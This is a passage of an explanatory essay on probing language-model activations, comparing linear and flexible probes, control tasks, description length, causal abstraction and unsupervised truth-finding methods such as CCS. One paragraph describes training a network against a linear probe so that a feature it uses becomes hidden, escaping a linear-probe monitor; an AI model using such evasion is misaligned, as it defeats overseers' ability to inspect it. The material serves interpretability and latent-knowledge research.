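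The country feature shared an axis with the food feature. A text's position along the axis was positive if the text mentioned food and negative if it didn't. The position was close to zero if the text mentioned a country and far from zero otherwise. The squared position alone predicted whether a text mentioned a country with an AUROC of 0.976. The two labels were independent in the data, so the network was not relying on a correlation between them.

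Syntax seemed to provide an example from a real language model. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix $B$ that makes the distance $\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert$ between the activations of two words match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. An algorithm then rebuilds the tree by linking the closest words. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced this distance with one based on a radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel,

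$$d_{ij}^2 = 2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which has the same number of parameters. They tested it on multilingual BERT in Basque, English, Finnish, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The share of correct links rose significantly in all six languages, by between 2.6 percentage points (Basque) and 8.4 (Tamil). They took this as evidence that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, perhaps because the RBF kernel resembles the formula for attention.

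That conclusion doesn't follow from the result. The new distance $d_{ij}$ increases whenever $\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert$ does, so for any $B$ the two probes rank all pairs of words in the same order. The rebuilt tree depends only on this order. The linear probe can therefore produce any tree that the RBF probe can, with the same $B$, so the gain must come from training finding a better $B$.

White and colleagues point out that the RBF probe probably gets more links right because its distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on the close pairs that determine the links. The RBF probe did worse than the linear one in English, Finnish and Korean on a second measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) also reports better results from RBF probes, but warns that the share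 of correct links is not a sufficient measure of a probe. The improvement is real, but it shows the effect of the fitting rule and doesn't settle whether BERT encodes syntax non-linearly.

### Reasons to expect linear features

Nanda looked for a linear representation in the Othello network because transformers consist mostly of matrix multiplications with a few non-linear steps in between. If features lie along directions, a later neuron can pick out any combination of them with one set of weights. Before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had bet that the underlying features were linear, while Wattenberg expected a truly non-linear representation.

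Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) turn the argument into a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Attention copies information from one token to another through a fixed matrix, and the model's last step multiplies the final activation by another fixed matrix to score every possible next token. If one of these matrices reads a feature, some fixed direction must carry that feature in every context. The theorem is close to true by definition, because it assumes that a linear step reads the feature. Transformers also contain layers of neurons that apply a non-linear function after their matrix. Two such neurons can compute $|x_1-x_2|$, the exclusive or of two binary features, so a model can use an exclusive or that no linear probe would find.

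One experiment trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but gave it a perceptron as its output step instead of the usual matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With other random starting weights, the model sometimes arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too. This supports the view that linear outputs push models towards linear features, at least in the last layer, where the usual output matrix is itself a linear probe for the next token.

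A different argument concerns questions that one could put to the model. Let $f(s)$ be the final activation after a text $s$, and $f(s,q)$ the final activation after the same text followed by a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model's log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" are $u^\top f(s,q)$, where $u$ is the difference between the output vectors for the two words. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, consider what happens if adding the question acts on the activation as an affine map, $f(s,q)=Af(s)+a$. In that case

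$$u^\top f(s,q) = (A^\top u)^\top f(s)+u^\top a,$$

so $A^\top u$ is the weight vector of a linear probe that predicts the model's answer before anyone asks the question. They also prove that, under some further conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have this property or none do. Linear readability would then not be an accident of one training run. But the proof doesn't show that real models have the affine map, and they leave it to future work to explain why linear properties emerge, "if they do at all".

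*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tested whether linear probes trained on a text's activations could reproduce the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B gave to each answer when asked a question about the text. The probes did this well for tense and truthfulness, but less well, or in only one model, for the text's language and subjectivity. The fit also varied with the layer and the wording of the question. Even for tense, the average KL divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's was about 0.02 in Llama but 0.23 in Gemma.

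They found that Llama was poor at telling subjective statements from objective ones, yet a linear probe on its middle layers could approximately recover its wrong answers. As with Othello, a researcher who trained probes only on the correct labels could easily have missed this linear structure.

Language models may even compute products that have no obvious use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes a test on statements about cities. Each statement followed "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half of the statements contained "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes identified almost perfectly the statements that had exactly one of "Alice" and "not". When the model's weights were shuffled, the probes did no better than 75% accuracy, the most that a linear probe can reach from the two features alone.

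A commenter on the post suggested that the features interfere with each other. If the vector for one feature changes slightly when the other is present, the activation is

$$x_1u+x_2v+x_1x_2e,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the usual vectors for the two features and $e$ is the small change. The product now has its own direction, so a linear probe can read the exclusive or even though the model never set out to compute it. But another commenter, who used a different model and combined the names with the sentiment of product reviews, got over 90% on each feature and at most 75% on the exclusive or. Researchers therefore can't count on a language model to make such combinations linearly readable.

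### Interpreting a linear null result

If a well-trained linear probe stays at chance, the average activations for each class must be nearly equal. The labels therefore can't be read along any single direction at that layer, and the difference between the averages isn't a useful steering vector. The model may still use the information in another form.

The obvious next step is to train a quadratic probe or a perceptron on the same activations. Li and colleagues' comparison with a random network is worth copying, because a flexible probe may learn the task on its own. If the flexible probe succeeds only on the trained network, the researcher must still find out whether the feature is non-linear or the labels are wrong.

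When a linear probe fails, splitting the data by a suspected second variable can help. In Othello, a linear probe for colour works on each player's moves separately, but with opposite signs, which suggests combining colour and turn into one label. A single linear probe then predicts this label on all moves. Truth probes can have a similar problem with negated statements, which is one reason to look for truth in two dimensions.

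In the country puzzle, splitting the texts by whether they mention food would also work. Among texts that mention food, those that also mention a country lie lower on the shared axis, and among the rest, those that mention a country lie higher. Combining the two labels with an exclusive or doesn't help, though. From the low end of the axis to the high end, the texts mention neither, a country only, both, and food only, so the combined label alternates between "no" and "yes" and no single threshold separates the two. Here the non-linearity is in the activations, not just in the choice of labels.

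A linear probe's failure to find a feature is the weakest evidence of its absence when someone has a reason to hide it. One person who solved the puzzle trained a new version of the classifier against a linear probe, rewarding the network for making "country" hard for the probe to read. The linear probe's final AUROC was 0.519 and a perceptron's was 0.974, while the classifier still identified all eight features with about 95% accuracy. A monitor that used only linear probes would have missed a feature that the network was using successfully.

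## Flexible probes: what the model encodes and what the probe learns

A high score from a flexible probe can also mislead, because the probe may have memorised which label goes with which input, or computed the property from simpler features, as Nanda suspects the perceptron did for disc colour in Othello.

### Arbitrary labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a widely used test for memorisation. Their probes predicted parts of speech, using the 45 tags of a standard collection of annotated English sentences. For the test, they drew one tag at random for each distinct word, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. These tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt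 and Liang call this a control task, and they define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

They trained probes on the first of the two context-sensitive layers of ELMo, an early language model. The rank-10 linear probe reduces the activation to 10 numbers before scoring the tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
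| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large perceptron beats the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and by 21.6 points on arbitrary ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since it would do nearly as well on arbitrary labels. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, unlike dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. The small perceptron has at most about 48,000 weights, close to the linear probe's 46,000, but it memorises more arbitrary tags.

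On a harder task, the more flexible probe was more accurate. The probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control version replaced the parent with the word itself, the sentence's first word or its last word, and made the same choice every time a given word appeared. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, found 89.0% of the real parents, and a perceptron with two hidden layers found 93.9%. On the control version they scored 82.4% and 92.0%. When each probe was tuned for selectivity, the perceptron was still 1.8 points more accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about trees, and that a perceptron may be the better choice in such cases.

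Control tasks detect memorisation, but they don't show whether a probe computes the property itself, because their tags are arbitrary and can only be memorised. Hewitt and Liang may have found evidence of such computation in the perceptron's errors. The perceptron often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had labelled it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the perceptron detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them. Researchers can test how much a probe can compute from the raw input by training it on the activations of an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did for Othello.

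### Two layers, two rankings

Hewitt and Liang made that comparison too. Their baseline passed ELMo's trained word vectors through a context network with random weights.

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Perceptron: accuracy | Perceptron: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
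| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 2 is 0.3 points better than the untrained network, which suggests that it learned something about parts of speech from training. With a perceptron, it is 0.1 points worse, but that gap is about the size of the sampling error on a test set of about 40,000 words, so the result is best read as a tie. A researcher who used only the perceptron would still have concluded that layer 2 gained nothing from training.

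Of the two trained layers, layer 1 has the higher accuracy with either probe, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity to predict part of speech, and that word identity is harder to extract from layer 2. If so, accuracy on layer 2 depends more on what ELMo has inferred from context. But the gain in selectivity comes entirely from the control labels, where the linear probe's accuracy falls from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2. A layer could raise its selectivity just by retaining less information about word identity, without representing parts of speech any better.

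### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a criterion for choosing probes. A probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, so the best probe is the one that gives the tightest bound, however flexible it is. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the property, because a probe can predict held-out labels only from information in the activations. Stańczak and colleagues also compared neuron probes by this bound, and the Gaussian probe often did poorly despite its accuracy.

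They also object to treating memorisation as a fault. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. If a share $u$ of the test words is new and the most common tag covers a share $m$ of them, the table's accuracy is $1-u(1-m)$. With $u=3\%$ and $m=15\%$, that is about 97.5%. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at remembering words, although learning words is a large part of learning a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, because a word's control tag never changes. In real tagging, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" but can be a verb in other sentences.

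Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion to Hewitt and Liang's about ELMo's second layer. They argue that a weaker probe makes it easier to misjudge what a layer contains, and that the linear probe's result shows at most that the information is more accessible in layer 2. They make the same argument about "Systems", saying that the more accurate probe misreads the activations less often overall, even if it makes this particular mistake more often.

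A linear probe does measure how accessible information is, rather than whether it is present. The argument that memorisation is acceptable is weaker, because it matters whether the model or the probe did the memorising. If a probe learns from its training labels that "dog" is a noun, that fact is stored in the probe's weights, and the activation only has to identify the word. Keeping some words out of the probe's training data and testing on those addresses the problem more directly than selectivity does. A lookup table then does no better than guessing the most common tag, while a probe that relies on a general feature of nouns can still succeed.

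### When every network gets the same score

Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about a property as the sentence does. This is awkward if the best probe is the one that extracts the most information, because an ideal probe could extract just as much from the sentence itself. In their proof, $S$ is the sentence, $T$ the label and $R=f(S)$ the activations. Processing a signal can't add information, so $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$. We can recover $S$ from $R$, so $I(T;S)\le I(T;R)$ as well.

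This argument also applies to untrained networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. A perfect probe would then get the same score on every layer of a trained model and on an untrained one. The ELMo results already show a trend in this direction, as the largest gap between the three sets of activations falls from 0.9 points with a linear probe to 0.3 with a perceptron.

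Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and write that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations". For example, the gap between a perfect probe on BERT and one on isolated words would measure how much information the rest of a sentence adds about a word's part of speech.

Their own experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore context. BERT's activations also identify the word, so they hold at least as much information as the fastText vectors, and the true gain from BERT can't be negative. For each estimate they trained 50 perceptrons and kept the best, yet in six of eleven languages the estimated gain for parts of speech was zero or negative. In English it was 0.16 bits out of 3.61, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. A negative estimate means that the probes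 predicted the tags less well from BERT than from fastText. For the labels on grammatical links, the estimated gain was positive in every language, but at most 12% of the total.

In practice, probing can measure how easy a property is to extract from the activations, compared with the input or another network. Pimentel and colleagues say that researchers should define ease of extraction more rigorously. They warn against relying on the number of layers in the probe, because a perceptron with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. One way to define ease of extraction is to fix the set of permitted predictors, as Xu and colleagues do. Another is to measure how much data the probe needs or how complicated a rule it needs.

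### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) takes the second approach. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, she needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to send that label. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

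In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. She sends the first block without a probe, at $\log_2K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain. The total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

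where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

Take 800 yes/no labels in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. For one property, the probe needs 0.5 bits per label after training on 100 examples, 0.3 after 200 and 0.2 after 400. The code takes

$$100+100(0.5)+200(0.3)+400(0.2)=290\text{ bits}.$$

For another property, the probe learns nothing from the first 100 examples and needs 1.0, 0.7 and then 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 420 bits. Someone who looked only at the final cross-entropy would call the two properties equally well encoded. If a probe trained on all 800 labels also needs 0.2 bits for each, or 160 in total, Voita and Titov would treat the remaining bits, 130 for the first property and 260 for the second, as the number needed to describe the probe.

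They also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and uses fewer bits for weights that needn't be precise. The two codes gave mostly similar results. The table shows results for a perceptron with two hidden layers on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's tags. Layer 0 contains word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real (thousand bits) | Online code: control (thousand bits) |
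|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the perceptron is more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones. This makes sense, since an arbitrary tag depends only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 lacks. The code for the arbitrary tags is still 75% longer, because the probe has to learn them word by word.

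Description length shows layer 1 encoding parts of speech better than layer 2, which agrees with accuracy and contradicts selectivity. The result is more stable than accuracy, which ranked the two layers differently with different random starting weights. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. On a second collection of text, a probe's accuracy was 97.8% on layer 1 of ELMo and 95.7% when that layer had random weights, while the code length rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. Coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) was an exception, because in layer 2 the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network, although the online code was longer.

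Description length still depends on the probe and the data. As the number of labels grows, the early blocks, which take more bits per label, become a smaller share of the total, and the average number of bits per label approaches the cross-entropy of a fully trained probe. With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, this average becomes equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' measure, which doesn't distinguish between networks. Comparing networks by description length is fair only with the same labels, number of examples and probe family. Voita and Titov got consistent results across ten probe settings, but all ten probes were perceptrons.

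### Newer models and the Turkish exception

Most of this debate concerned ELMo and BERT. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) repeats the control-task comparison on 25 models, up to Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in six languages. Li and Subramani trained linear probes and perceptrons with 64 hidden units to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. The perceptrons rarely had higher selectivity than the linear probes. In the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both kinds of probe predicted inflection with 97% to 98% accuracy, but selectivity was 48 points for the linear probe and 41 for the perceptron.

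In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe identified 61% of English lexemes and a perceptron 90%. Accuracy on arbitrary labels rose just as much, from 49% to 81%, so the perceptron's higher score isn't strong evidence for a non-linear code. Low selectivity doesn't mean much here either, because the real task is itself largely a test of memory. A probe can get most lexemes right by remembering the base form of each word it has seen.

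Turkish was the main exception, since perceptrons often had higher selectivity there, especially for lexemes. Li and Subramani take this to mean that a perceptron can sometimes extract real linguistic information that a linear probe misses. The accuracies point to a different explanation. These are the results a quarter of the way through a small model trained only on Turkish:

| Probe | Real lexemes | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
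|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.8 |
| Perceptron | 53.6% | 35.1% | 18.5 |

The perceptron was far worse at finding lexemes, and was more selective only because its accuracy on arbitrary labels fell even further. With thousands of lexemes to choose from, the linear probe had more capacity to memorise, because it has a separate weight for every combination of lexeme and activation entry, while the perceptron has to pass everything through 64 units. The Turkish results are therefore not good evidence that the models encode lexemes non-linearly. They are also a reason to report both accuracies alongside selectivity.

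### Flexible maps in causal tests

Sutter and colleagues show that flexibility causes the same trouble for interventions, which test whether changing the activations changes the output. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A researcher trains an invertible map that turns the activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these to a variable in the algorithm. To test the map, the researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, maps the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

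Researchers usually restrict the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction, a perfect map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables.
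- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can itself compute the algorithm's result after a swap, then output an activation that makes the network produce that result.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the map could be overfitted. But Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps and tested them on held-out data. One task was to complete sentences about two people. For example, a sentence about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. A non-linear map matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps worked worse in the last layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network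 kept the result of each comparison. With non-linear maps, that difference disappeared.

No kind of map succeeded with an algorithm that copies the first input, and accuracy stayed near 50%. Additional experiments suggest the non-linear map was too small, since the activations did seem to contain the input.

The simplest map that works still reflects what the network has learned, much as a shorter code does for Voita and Titov. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only at the end. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and point out that the earlier debate about probes never settled this either.

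### Choosing a probe for each meaning of "encodes"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several different claims, which call for different probes and different comparisons.

| Meaning of "the model encodes it" | Suitable probe | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the label | The best-performing probe available, scored by held-out cross-entropy | The base rate of the labels |
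| A linear step could read it | A linear probe, with several fitting methods and penalties | An untrained network and arbitrary labels |
| The network has made it easier to extract | One fixed family, scored by description length | The input layer and an untrained network, with the same labels |
| The activations reflect a general category, beyond the identity of each word | Any family, tested on words absent from the probe's training data | The commonest label |
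| The network uses it | A simple map, preferably linear, fixed before the intervention | The same kind of map on an untrained network |

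## Probe choice in tests of latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but may not reveal in its output. A probe trained on labelled statements can be checked only on questions whose answers people already know. The harder cases are questions whose answers nobody can verify, and questions that the model answers wrongly even though its activations point to the right answer.

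### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed training a truth probe with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other features in a language model to behave this way. The method has four steps:

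1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and collect the activations for both.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Without this step, the probe could simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a linear probe with a logistic output. If it gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, the loss for the pair is

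$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

4. Answer "yes" to a question if the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The total loss is 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9. The loss does not determine which side of the boundary means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

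CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after correcting for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Prompts that began with wrongly answered questions gave the most suggestive result. They lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still separated right from wrong even though the model's answers had got worse.

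### Other directions and other features

An accuracy of 71% is less impressive when compared with that of random probes. Coin flips would average 52% on 400 test questions, because the better of two scores is kept and is never below 50%. Linear probes with random, untrained weights do much better, and are right about 75% of the time on some of the easier datasets. CCS still clearly beats them, but their accuracy is surprising because a random direction in 1,024 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. A random probe can reach 75% only if the gap between right and wrong answers dominates the variation in the activations, which makes finding the truth on those datasets easy for almost any method.

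CCS doesn't find a unique direction either. Running it repeatedly, with each new direction required to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, gives 20 directions with only a slight loss of accuracy. In UnifiedQA the second direction scored 91%, compared with 92% for the first. Removing only the mean difference direction from the activations reduced both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%, which suggests that the model doesn't have 20 or more separate truth-like features, though the CCS directions alone could be read that way. The CCS directions were probably tilted away from the gap between the class averages, so removing one left much of the gap in place, as removing LDA's direction did in the earlier worked example.

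Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency doesn't single out truth. Let $h$ be any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters or whether most people would say yes to it. A probe that outputs $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ answers every question with $h$, and its loss is exactly zero because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

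This proof allows the probe to be any function, but CCS uses a linear one. A linear probe can't use a property that moves both activations of a pair in the same direction, because $p^+$ and $p^-$ would rise together. The score has to be high for the "Yes" version when $h$ holds and for the "No" version when it doesn't, so the activations must contain a direction for the exclusive or of the property and the appended answer. Language models represent some such combinations, as the test with "Alice", "Bob" and "not" showed, but apparently not all of them. Linearity therefore gives CCS some protection that the theorem doesn't account for.

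Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt at random with the word "Banana" or "Shed". CCS classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of its runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead included a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes learned Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general views in the same words every time, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions where it differed from the truth.

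Two other unlabelled methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked up "Banana" and Alice's explicit opinion instead of the reviews' sentiment. The sentiment was still visible in the activations, though less prominent, so a probe trained on sentiment labels could probably have recovered it. The conclusion here depended more on the training signal than on the shape of the probe's decision boundary. But using labels brings back the original problem, because on questions that people get wrong, a labelled probe may learn what people would say.

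### Variance in place of consistency

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. For each contrast pair, they subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation, then took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. According to a calculation that Farquhar and colleagues cite, this method achieves 97% to 98% of CCS's performance in the original experiments, although it has no consistency requirement.

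A team at EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, worked out why. Let $A$ and $B$ be the scores of the two statements in a pair along some direction. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The left side is large when both scores vary a lot and when one tends to be high while the other is low. The last term therefore favours negation consistency, but the first two favour any prominent feature. Suppose the scores along the truth direction each have variance 1 and a correlation of $-0.9$, which makes the left side 3.8. A second direction with variance 3 and no correlation gives 6, so the principal component would follow the second direction. CCS would select the truth direction here, because it can rescale the scores and their original size gives no advantage. If the second direction also had a strong negative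 correlation, as the "Banana" feature presumably did, CCS could select it instead. This is consistent with *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which describes CCS as implicitly assuming that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after normalisation has removed the appended word.

EleutherAI's team gave each term in this formula its own weight, and added terms for agreement between paraphrases and for a few labelled examples. They tested the probes on models that give false answers when cued. The settings that did best on average across all layers included variance and left out negation consistency. These settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the mean difference and 0.611 for the principal component. The gaps are small, and the team called the project largely unsuccessful, but the results don't support the idea that such probes work because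 of negation consistency.

### Alice, Bob and harder sums

Mallen and Belrose (2023) introduced the models that give wrong answers on cue in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. In the first version of the paper, they fine-tuned 24 models to judge additions as one of two characters would. Alice is always right, while Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model should answer "True" to "3 + 29 = 32. Alice:" and to "3 + 29 = 42. Bob:". Half of the statements are false according to both characters, so truth is not just the opposite of Bob's opinion.

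The probes were trained on Alice's easy sums, in which the shorter number has at most two digits, and tested on Bob's hard ones, in which it has at least four. On Alice's sums, the truth matches what the model is about to answer, but on Bob's the two can differ. A probe that scores well on Bob's sums has therefore found something closer to the truth than to the model's output, and it works on problems harder than any it was trained on.

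The mean difference probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.81 against the correct labels, compared with 0.89 for the models' own answers to Alice's hard sums. The last version of the paper covers 12 datasets, including world capitals, science questions and product reviews. In that version, the best probe on Bob's hard questions is logistic regression on contrast pairs. It recovers 75% of the gap between the model's AUROC when answering as Bob and its AUROC when answering as Alice. At 100%, the probe would do as well on Bob's questions as the model's own output does on Alice's.

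The table shows what happened in between. The last two columns use questions of all difficulties, so only their rankings, not their values, can be compared with the first column.

| Probe | First version: AUROC, easy to hard sums | Last version: gap recovered, addition | Last version: gap recovered, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 76% | 81% |
| Mean difference | 0.81 | 92% | 76% |
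| LDA | 0.73 | 71% | 73% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 92% | 89% |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | not tested | 98% | 85% |
| CCS | 0.71 | 89% | 66% |
| Principal component of pair differences | 0.69 | 96% | 66% |

The mean-difference probe still beats logistic regression on addition. It probably lost first place overall because the average now includes other tasks, not because the earlier result was corrected. Addition examples, like Marks and Tegmark's templated statements, contain little irrelevant variation, so a probe has little to correct for. LDA corrects for such variation most strongly but still ranks last among the probes trained with labels, perhaps because its covariance is hard to estimate.

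The choice of activations mattered more than the choice between the two leading methods. On average, moving from a single activation to a contrast pair added 8 percentage points for logistic regression and 9 for the mean difference, while the two methods differed by 4 or 5 points. The choice of layer could also reverse the conclusion. In middle layers, probes trained with labels tracked the truth whichever character was speaking. In later layers, they often tracked the answer the model was about to give instead, and then scored worse than chance on Bob's statements. Someone who probed only a late layer could have concluded that the model stops representing the truth when it answers as Bob.

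CCS and the principal component almost never made this mistake. When they predicted anything, it was nearly always the truth. Their main advantage is that they can train on questions nobody can label, but adding such questions made them worse. When Mallen and Belrose trained them on both characters and all difficulties, AUROC on Bob's hard sums fell from 0.71 to 0.53 for CCS and from 0.69 to 0.57 for the principal component. Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest this may be because more varied data give other features more chances to be the most prominent.

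The ranking changed again when the aim was only to detect anomalies. Mallen and Belrose fitted a Gaussian to the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy sums, then flagged examples whose scores lay far from it. This separated Bob's hard sums from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.996 using LDA scores and 0.983 using the mean difference. They suggest that a probe that generalises unpredictably is useful here because its scores are more unusual on unfamiliar examples.

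### Negated statements and a second dimension

Mallen and Belrose's probes had to work despite a change of speaker. Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed on an apparently smaller change, the addition of the word "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the failure on negations. They proposed that truth occupies a plane, with one direction that works for all statements and another that reverses for negated ones. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let $p$ be $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. Leaving out shifts that depend only on topic or on polarity, the activation is roughly

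$$x\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-dependent one. Among affirmative statements, true and false differ along $t_G+t_P$. Among negated ones, they differ along $t_G-t_P$. A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to

$$(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

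On negated statements, the probe works if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and ranks false statements above true ones if $t_P$ is longer.

A more flexible classifier wouldn't help, because affirmative statements alone contain no evidence about how negation changes the activations. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was already a multilayer perceptron. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in each class would help even the simplest probe, because $t_P$ then cancels out of the class averages and the difference between them points along $t_G$.

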